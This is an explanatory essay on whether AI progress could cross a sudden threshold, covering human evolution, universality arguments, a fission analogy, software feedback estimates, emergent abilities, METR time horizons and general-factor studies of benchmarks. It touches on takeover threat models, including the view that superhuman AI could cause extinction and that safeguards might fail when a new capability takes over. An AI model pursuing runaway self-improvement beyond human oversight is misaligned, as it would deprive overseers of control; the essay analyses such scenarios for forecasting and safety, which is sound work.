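Some AI researchers see human evolution as a warning. Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated about six million years ago, and the human brain resembles an enlarged primate brain. Yet humans now control the habitats of every other ape. If a modest change in a brain could have such large consequences, a modest improvement in an AI system might too.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that evolution selected chimpanzees' ancestors for the number of surviving offspring, not for technology, science or culture, and an individual may gain little from passing knowledge on. Once selection began to favour cultural skills, they could improve quickly from a low base. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model more useful, so they should find such improvements earlier and progress should be smoother.

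Ngo (2020) gives this objection a mixed assessment in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Ngo assigns a 45% probability to explanations like Christiano's and 40% to the idea that culture is of little use until other skills are good enough. In the second case, even a developer who aimed for culture from the start might see a sudden jump. In Ngo's example, a skill passed along a chain of learners lasts about ten steps on average if each learner copies it correctly 90% of the time, and about twenty if each does so 95% of the time. Ngo also suspects that developers sometimes overlook simple but powerful improvements for years, which could make progress abrupt when they notice them.

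A commenter on Ngo's post replied that some skills are harder to copy than others. A population might reach the copying accuracy needed to pass on fishing long before it reaches the accuracy needed to pass on house-building. Its total number of skills could then rise gradually, even if each skill has its own threshold.

A different objection, from Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), is that the step from having no symbolic language or cumulative technology to having both can happen only once. Language models learn from human writing from the start, so they don't have to wait for a culture to develop. This weakens the analogy with the rise of humans, but it doesn't rule out a different threshold that AI has yet to cross.

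Human history shows that a threshold in consequences is possible, since humans came to dominate their relatives with a brain built on the same plan. It also shows that tests of individual ability can miss what matters most. Someone who had measured only the memory and reasoning of early humans would have had little reason to predict cities, because cities also depended on how well groups preserved and combined knowledge.

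But human evolution is only one case, so we can't tell from it how often such transitions happen, and only a species that had already gone through one could ask. We also can't tell which change was decisive, since brain size, language, social life and technology all changed in the same lineage. Whether the change was small is debatable too. Brain size tripled, which is a large increase by most standards, and six million years is about 240,000 generations at 25 years each.

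The transition was also slow relative to a human lifetime. Hominins were making stone tools at least 2.5 million years ago, and even the roughly 40,000 years since elaborate tool kits became common span 1,600 generations. No individual human took over the planet, and a person who grew up alone on an island would have little of the power we associate with human intelligence. The evidence therefore concerns large, cooperating populations that accumulated knowledge over a very long time. It does not directly support the claim that a single, slightly more capable mind could gain control quickly.

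That slow pace is not a reliable guide to AI either. People have to pass on knowledge through years of imperfect teaching, whereas developers can copy a trained model exactly and run many copies at once. If human progress was slow mainly because learning and population growth were slow, AI systems could go through a similar transition much faster. But if it was slow because people had to test ideas in the physical world, copying models would speed up the transition much less.

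## Arguments for and against a threshold in AI

Human evolution may suggest that AI has a threshold, but it can't show where one would be. Two other arguments for a threshold don't depend on comparing AI with human evolution. The first is that general intelligence is all or nothing, as universality is in computers. The second is that AI will pass a critical point when it speeds up its own development enough. Test results for AI models are relevant to both arguments, though sudden changes in scores are easy to misread.

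### Universal computers and universal minds

An adding machine can't play chess, however fast it runs, but an ordinary computer can because it is universal. Given enough memory and time, a universal machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Alan Turing described such a machine in 1936. A machine that falls just short of universality can never do certain computations, and making it faster doesn't help.

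Some alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, believe general intelligence works the same way. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some abilities are all or nothing, as universality in computers shows.
2. Human thought has such an ability. People can form new concepts, build further concepts out of those, and in this way model anything that follows rules, from grammar to quantum mechanics. Some problems are too big to hold in mind, but pen and paper help, so the remaining limits are only a matter of quantity.
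3. Any mind that copes with a world larger than itself needs this ability, because it can't know in advance what kind of problem will come next.
4. A mind with this ability works differently from one that applies a fixed stock of learned methods, because it can make new methods for itself.

They conclude that an AI system either has general intelligence or lacks it.

Supporters of the argument also point to probability theory, where a few requirements for consistent reasoning lead to a single set of rules. Mathematics might similarly allow only one way to be generally intelligent. They add that people can work out why any animal does what it does. If minds were only collections of special skills, an octopus might carry out successful plans that no human could follow. The evidence from animals is weak, because people might not recognise a plan they couldn't follow, and humans could understand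 octopuses by being further along the same scale of intelligence.

The argument supports a threshold in mechanism, but its supporters don't expect results to jump at once. Humans, for example, had modern brains long before they had cities. A new general component in an AI system might start with few resources and little control over what the system does. Tests at that stage would mostly measure the system's older methods, and safeguards designed for those methods might fail when the new component took over.

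Critics reply that even very simple systems can be universal. In a system called Rule 110, a row of black and white cells changes step by step, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 is universal, though it is impractical for ordinary computing. If general intelligence can also arise in very simple systems, the neural networks of the 1990s may already have been past the threshold. They would then differ from today's models only in speed, memory and knowledge, which all come in degrees.

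Supporters answer that a mind needs a universal way of handling rich concepts about the world, not just a universal component, and that it must first gather a critical mass of those concepts. Otherwise, they argue, early AI researchers would have succeeded when they wrote rules of reasoning by hand. But this answer weakens the comparison with computers, because a mind can gather concepts one at a time, and nothing in the theory of computing implies that it changes suddenly when it reaches a certain number.

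Another reply is that universality is all or nothing, but nothing dramatic happens when a system reaches it. Adding a Q to a typewriter that has every other letter makes it able to produce any English word, but the typist gains only a few words. An AI system could similarly become universal as the range of its methods steadily grows. In that case, researchers could learn a great deal from systems just below the threshold.

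Supporters argue that a universal system could sustain its own progress by building one new idea on another, without waiting for people or experiments to correct each step. Critics point out that AI already helps people do AI research, and ask why a universal system would create a much stronger feedback loop. Supporters say existing data may already contain the answers to many scientific questions. For example, AI found better ways to predict the shapes of proteins than people had. If the answers are already in the data, a system that thinks fast could make progress more quickly than slow experiments would allow. The argument now depends on how strong the feedback is, and no longer on whether the system is universal.

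The universality argument is also hard to test. One proposal is to train a model only on what people knew up to a certain date and see whether it makes later discoveries. If it makes discoveries that came soon after that date, supporters can say that it merely combined known ideas. Failing to make discoveries that came much later would show little, because most people would fail too. A better test would remove an entire field, such as computational complexity theory, from the training data and give the model the problems that led people to develop that field. If each new model got a little further than the last, and researchers found the same internal processes in all of them, that would be strong evidence against a threshold in mechanism.

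### The nuclear chain reaction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, make a different argument. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an article on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI progress to nuclear fission. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Starting from 1,000 splits, a tiny difference in this factor has a huge effect:

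| Multiplication factor | Splits in generation 100 | Splits in generation 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 366 | almost certainly none |
| 1.01 | 2,705 | about 21 million |

A little more uranium smoothly raises the average number of further fissions each fission causes from 0.99 to 1.01, and the chain reaction changes from one that dies out to one that grows. The neutrons are the same in both cases, so this threshold comes from feedback and involves no new mechanism.

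*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the same website, describes how Enrico Fermi's team crossed this threshold in 1942. With a factor of 1.0006, radiation from the pile of uranium and graphite doubled every two minutes. After 28 minutes it had risen about 16,000-fold, and Fermi shut the pile down. If the factor had been 0.65% higher, the reaction would have run out of control.

Fermi calculated in advance that his nuclear pile would become critical between layers 56 and 57. Below the threshold, each stray neutron sets off a chain of splits that dies out. The average number of splits in the chain is roughly 1 / (1 − factor), where the factor is the average number of new splits each split causes. That is 10 at a factor of 0.90, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. A physicist can therefore measure the growing response as workers add layers and estimate where it will become unlimited. Yudkowsky and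 Soares fear that AI developers are building more powerful systems without the kind of understanding that let Fermi predict the threshold.

### What would multiply in AI?

In AI, the closest equivalent of the multiplication factor is how much each improvement speeds up the next. Better AI does research faster, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, so the remaining ones take more work.

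Suppose that AI does all the research and first takes one year to double its own efficiency. If faster research outweighs the growing difficulty of discoveries, each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings would then take 6.5 years and twenty would take 8.8. If the growing difficulty outweighs the faster research, each doubling might take 10% longer, so ten would take 16 years and twenty would take 57. Below the threshold, a chain reaction dies out, but AI progress would continue more and more slowly.

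Economists describe the balance with *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, outcomes that Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls "foom" and "fizzle". Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past data that feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of research. But according to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimates of *r* for image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Researchers also lack good measures of past research effort and the progress it produced.

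The comparison with fission is also imperfect because the multiplication factor in AI can change as capability grows. In a pile, the amount of uranium sets the factor, which stays fixed as the neutrons multiply. In AI, capability affects its own growth rate, so the factor might start above the threshold and fall below it when the easy improvements run out.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that the outcome also depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to its better successor. In the example where each doubling takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings would fit into ten years. That is impossible if training a model or making a chip always takes some minimum time. With a fixed minimum, capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it can't become infinite by a particular date.

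Generation time explains why Fermi could control the pile. At a multiplication factor of 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations. This took two minutes because a small share of neutrons emerge late, which raised the average generation time to about a tenth of a second. If the factor had been 0.65% higher, the reaction would have grown even without the late neutrons, too fast for anyone to respond. Similar delays in AI, such as long training runs and physical experiments, might matter as much for safety as the multiplication factor.

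The most direct evidence about feedback comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying research at the AI company Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate, which is that Anthropic's models have improved on an index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure is 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the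 evaluators found most informative.

These results suggest that the loop exists, but not that it has passed the threshold. Progress could double in speed once and then continue at a steady rate. If AI were above the threshold, doubling times should keep shrinking even when companies don't add computing power and staff any faster than before. If the acceleration levelled off while AI did a growing share of the research, that would count against the feedback argument.

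Besides feedback, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest other ways a model might cross a threshold. It might gain long-term memory or the ability to keep learning after training, or the last of several necessary abilities might become good enough. They don't claim to know which, so smooth progress so far can't refute them. They also say their main argument doesn't need a threshold, because it assumes only that AI will keep improving until it surpasses people. They think the possibility of a threshold is a reason to act soon.

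### Hanson and Christiano

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that general intelligence depends on finding one missing piece. In a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that a capable mind depends on many separate pieces of knowledge and many tools. He admired Cyc, a project to write down common-sense facts by hand, because its founders understood how much a mind has to know. On this view, different teams make different improvements and then copy or buy them from one another, so no single team is likely to get far ahead of the others.

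The success of language models partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The models needed vast amounts of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on content would suggest. But they learned from it through one general training method, without anyone entering facts by hand, which fits better with Yudkowsky's emphasis on powerful general methods. Hanson's position counts against a threshold in mechanism. It would be hard to defend if a small design change improved a model at nearly everything at once and competitors couldn't soon copy the change.

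Paul Christiano expects progress to be continuous but very fast. He thinks many well-funded developers will try to profit from slightly weaker AI systems before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that this would make the transformation obvious before the situation became desperate. Researchers could test systems slightly below human level, and governments would have time to respond. The article compares this kind of progress to the Industrial Revolution, which looks like part of a smooth exponential curve on a graph of British economic output.

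Christiano has proposed a testable version of the prediction, which is that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this "slow" scenario requires growth of about 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever sustained. At 3%, which is closer to recent growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

Yudkowsky replies that intermediate systems can exist without being useful or lasting long. The nuclear pile in Chicago was almost critical only about an hour before it became critical, and the Wright brothers didn't start with an aeroplane that flew 80% slower. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to measure. A pile's neutron multiplication factor rises gradually while its power output rises sharply, and AI capability could likewise rise gradually while its economic effects rise sharply.

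### Fifty steps in a row

Smooth improvement can produce a threshold in performance without any feedback. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right to complete it. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Reliability on each step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Number of steps with an even chance of success |
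|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | about 7 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | about 14 |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | about 69 |
| 0.999 | 95.1% | about 693 |

An improvement from 0.95 to 0.99 would look minor on a test of single steps, but it raises success on the whole task from about one attempt in thirteen to three in five. The last column changes more evenly. Each time the error rate halves, the model can handle a task about twice as long.

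The ability to correct mistakes has a similar effect. If a model with a reliability of 0.95 noticed and repaired half its errors, its chance of completing the task would rise from 7.7% to 28%, and if it repaired nine in ten, to 78%. A model could therefore become much more useful by learning to check its work, even if it made as many mistakes as before.

Real failures are not so independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every attempt had been a coin toss, the model would have succeeded all six times on only one task in 64, and failed all six times on just as few. Many failures must therefore come from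 something the model could not do, rather than from bad luck at one step among many.

A developer who tracks reliability on single steps could anticipate this kind of threshold, but very high reliability is hard to measure. In a note on the limits of its tests, METR (2026) estimated that measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Nearly all of the tasks would also have to be free of faults, because even a perfect model would score only 98% if 2% of them were broken.

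### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, drew attention to sudden jumps in what models could do as they grew larger. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3, an early language model, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems, but the score rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Such results raised the worry that larger models might gain dangerous abilities without warning.

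In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods. One gave credit only if the whole answer was exactly right, and the other only if the model rated the correct option above every alternative.

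Exact scoring creates a jump in the same way as the 50-step task. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also made image-recognition models appear to gain emergent abilities by choosing a strict scoring method.

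This was good evidence that many of the jumps were performance crossing a threshold while the underlying progress was steady, a possibility Wei and colleagues had raised. But "mirage" is too strong a word for the effect on users. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is useless to the recipient, even if a partial-credit score would rate it highly.

But scoring doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain quality, then began to improve. This held even with scores that gave partial credit.

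Some of these abilities are still predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave models extra training on a task and found that the ability appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. They used this to predict, in some cases, when the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Researchers who give weaker models this extra training can therefore anticipate some abilities that would surprise people who look only at test scores.

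A model can develop a new mechanism before its results change. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a tiny model that learned to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours. It first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. Much later in training, it suddenly began to answer the new ones correctly. The researchers examined its internal workings and found that a general method for addition had been forming gradually long before its score on new examples jumped.

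This is similar, on a very small scale, to what supporters of the universality argument expect, because a new process appeared and test scores alone gave little sign of it. But it formed gradually, and researchers who knew what to look for could watch it form. Nobody has yet shown that a large model acquires anything like general intelligence in this way.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, expresses a model's ability as a task length. METR estimates how long human experts take on each of its tasks, most of which involve software, then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. The model may finish a task of that length much faster than the expert.

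Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, though with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March considered that forecast much too cautious. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

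METR's update of November 20, 2026, describes AI capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, evaluated models on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

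METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models. The model was substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check, but METR thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research.

A steady exponential trend is evidence against a large jump in average performance on METR's tasks. It is also relevant to feedback, because a process above the critical point should eventually grow faster than an exponential. METR tested for this with models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential curve fitted much better than one that shot up towards infinity. Those models came out before the acceleration at Anthropic, so the result can't show whether AI has come closer to the threshold since then.

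The trend also depends on using human time as the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's graph need not mean that the underlying ability is growing steadily, and a jump could mean that a model has reached a range where task length matters little.

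Individual time horizons are less certain than the trend. METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves could lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and could double 80% horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

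Such errors make it hard to recognise a threshold from a single new model. An increase from 5 hours to 12 is a little more than one doubling, well within the uncertainty of the measurement. A jump of several doublings between two similar models, on more than one set of tasks, would be much better evidence of a threshold in performance. For feedback, the gap between checkable tasks and judgment may matter more. If automating AI research requires good judgment about which questions to pursue, models could keep doubling their time horizons on software while people still set the pace of research. That pace could then change quickly once the models' judgment caught up, with little warning from a graph of time horizons on software tasks.

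## Is there a common factor in AI models?

Researchers can look for a common factor in AI models much as they do in mice or magpies, by treating each model as an individual and each benchmark as a test. Unlike animals, models don't get hungry or frightened, and they can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so their scores contain much less noise.

### From 29 models to 156

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), next-word prediction (31%) and reasoning (17%). Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, which suggests that some changes improve one ability at the expense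 of another.

The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as expected with barely more AI models than tasks. The comprehension and reasoning factors correlated at 0.51. As in the study of pet dogs, finding several factors doesn't rule out a general factor above them.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had far more data. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, many of them near-copies, and kept 591 that were reasonably distinct. Scores on 12 tests all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. The average is usually 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and Poirier and colleagues found 0.185 in animals. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a narrower factor covered knowledge and reading.

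Part of that strength comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 came from a single collection of exam questions, and the three tests of factual knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were almost the same test. None of the 12 measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned from its training data.

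Newer and larger samples of benchmarks give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it at more than 0.76. The factor also extends to creative work. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of tasks in six areas, including stories, humour and scientific ideas, and one factor explained 81.5% of the variance between areas. On five tasks given to both models and people, creativity was more general in the models.

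Unusual tests may fit the pattern less well. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave models three tests adapted from psychology. Scores on one, which involved choosing the missing piece of a visual pattern, barely correlated with average scores on ordinary benchmarks (0.09). They tested only ten models, too few to be conclusive, but magpies' general factor also looked weaker when researchers added a social task.

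### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No model has taken every benchmark, and a benchmark stops being informative once most new models get nearly full marks. The research group Epoch AI deals with both problems by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

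1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it 12%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks they were tested on, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never played each other.

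The original version of the index used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI has since rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it requires at least four benchmark results for each model. A highly specialised model can score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks, including seven that *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July.

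The index's formula assumes that a single number is enough to describe a model, so the index can't show that this is true. A better test is how well the formula predicts individual scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, its predictions explained 81% of the variance on average. But some of the errors formed a pattern, with Claude models tending to score above their predictions on a coding benchmark and below them on one that involved images.

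Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns in the raw scores. The first principal component had only positive weights and captured about half the variance, which corresponds to an average correlation of just under 0.5 if the analysis covers a few dozen benchmarks. The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

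These percentages are approximate because Epoch AI filled in the many missing scores with estimates based on similar models, which can make the data look more orderly than they are. But Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) still found both tendencies in newer models, although the gap between mathematics and the general index had shrunk to a point or less in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

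### Did the common factor weaken?

Krakauer asks whether the factor has changed as models have improved. The data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks. These benchmarks test broad knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance in those 19 models' scores.

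Much of this reflects progress over time. Newer models are better at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate in a sample that spans several years. To account for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The average correlation was still 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. A model that beat its contemporaries on one benchmark usually beat them on the others too. A straight line can't remove all the effects of time if progress speeds up, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.

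Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using four of the benchmarks. The last column of the table shows roughly how much the first component would explain if the benchmarks were unrelated and correlated only by chance.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | First component by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | about 70% |
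| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | about 50% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | about 50% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | about 60% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign of specialisation. In the earlier period, companies mostly built larger models in the same way, so all abilities rose together. The reasoning models that followed work through a problem at length before answering, so they gained more in some areas than in others.

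The explanation is plausible, but the figures barely support it. The 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from four. If four models took unrelated tests, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance by chance, so the 64% is compatible with there being no common factor. It is also compatible with a very strong one, because a correlation of 0.43 in a sample of four could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.98. Krakauer acknowledges that this sample is too small for a significance test.

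The drop to 80% rests on slightly more data, but it could also be chance. Another possible cause is that the best models were approaching full marks on the older benchmarks. When nearly all models get the same score, there is little variation left to correlate. In the pooled data, the first component of the four benchmarks stayed above 90% throughout, and no second factor was statistically significant.

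Krakauer finds further signs of specialisation after removing the first component from the five-benchmark data. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this to mean that models trade one skill for another, but the method produces negative correlations by itself. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, removing the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, so a model above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, the expected correlation is −0.25, almost the same as Krakauer's −0.24.

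Scores in competition mathematics still correlated with scores in graduate science, and scores in school arithmetic with scores in programming, so there may be narrower abilities as well as the general one.

Krakauer's last piece of evidence is that the first component changed direction by 6.4 degrees when one model, DeepSeek V3, entered the sample. That is a small change, which leaves the direction almost the same. Removing the same model from the full sample changed the direction by 5.6 degrees, so the result is better evidence of one unusual model than of a new era. The common factor may have weakened since 2024, but Haznitrama and colleagues found one in 156 models, which suggests that it hasn't disappeared.

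### How a population of models differs from a population of animals

AI companies build each model to beat the last one on many benchmarks at once, whereas nobody breeds wild magpies to do well on cognitive tests. The companies know which benchmarks are popular, can train for them, and choose which results to publish. If a company improves its mathematics, programming and science data in the same year, its scores in all three subjects will rise together even if each improvement helped with only one subject.

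Models also learn from largely the same text. The web contains history, law, algebra and computer code, so a model that learns more from it will improve in all of them. Many models are also modified versions of the same earlier models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 within a category, but warns that samples covering many years inflate such correlations.

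Differences in model size also cause scores on different tasks to correlate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the number of parameters. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is mainly a stand-in for size.

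That conclusion goes too far. A correlation of 0.48 is still about as high as the usual figure for people. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated with size at only 0.54, so size accounted for less than a third of the factor's variation. Kearns's other main evidence is that the dominant factor split into two of similar strength in a statistical model that included size. But almost the same split appeared without size in the model, once Kearns had rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and ceilings.

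Even if size explained the whole factor, the factor would still matter, because it would mean developers could improve a model at nearly everything by making it larger, just as more neurons might make a species better at many tasks.

### One ability or many purchases?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve only that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must improve each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

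Correlations between skills can't show whether a common ability causes them. Suppose each skill depends on the developer's overall budget and some luck specific to that skill. If budget contributes three times as much variance as luck, every pair of skills will correlate at 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75, even though improving one skill doesn't improve any other. A common factor can therefore exist without a common ability, as Thomson showed for people.

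The warning signs of a threshold would differ between the two worlds. In the deep world, one discovery could raise every ability at once, including dangerous ones that nobody had aimed for or thought to test. In the contingent world, a sudden rise in every ability would require breakthroughs in many areas at once, and developers' spending on training data would give some indication of which skills were coming next.

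AI history contains examples of both. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, could beat any human at the board game Go but do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports the contingent world, though they might buy such data even if it helped with other tasks too.

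Beaty and colleagues' creativity results may be slight evidence for the deep world if developers put less separate effort into humour and metaphor than into programming, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

### Does learning one subject improve others?

Training experiments are better evidence because a researcher can train a model on one subject and measure how its performance in others changes. If the common factor is deep, training on mathematics should improve performance in science and puzzles almost as much as training on those subjects would, whereas if it is contingent, training on mathematics should improve only mathematics.

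*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran this experiment on a small language model, Qwen3-4B. Separate copies of the model each practised on 5,000 problems from a single subject through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the model to correct answers. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on tests of all four subjects.

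| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +26 | +9 | +9 | +4 |
| Science | +21 | +27 | +4 | +2 |
| Logic | +24 | +13 | +77 | +3 |
| Puzzles | +18 | +19 | +13 | +27 |

The model improved at mathematics whichever subject it trained on. On average, training on another subject gave 82% of the gain in mathematics that came from training on mathematics itself. The equivalent figure was 50% for science, but only about 11% for logic and 12% for puzzles. We would not expect such an uneven pattern in either world. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in its initial training on text, so further training on any subject helped it use what it knew, while logic and puzzles were less familiar and required their own training.

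*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar division. Models got better at mathematics, programming and science when trained in other areas, but improving at logic, simulation and questions about tables mostly required training on those tasks. Even in mathematics and programming, scores improved much less on the harder tests than on the easier ones.

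Some of what transfers may be very basic. Before training, Yang and colleagues' model scored about 10% on the four-option science test, where guessing would have given 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After mathematics training it still scored only 20%. At least part of that gain probably came from learning to finish an answer in the right format, rather than from better scientific reasoning.

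Training in one subject can also weaken a model's skill in another. A copy that had practised science scored 38% on the science test, but further training on mathematics cut this to 25%. A copy that practised mathematics first and then science scored 41% on the science test. A copy that practised mathematics, science and logic together did about as well as the specialised copies in mathematics and science, and better in logic. So one model can hold several skills at once, but it may need training in each.

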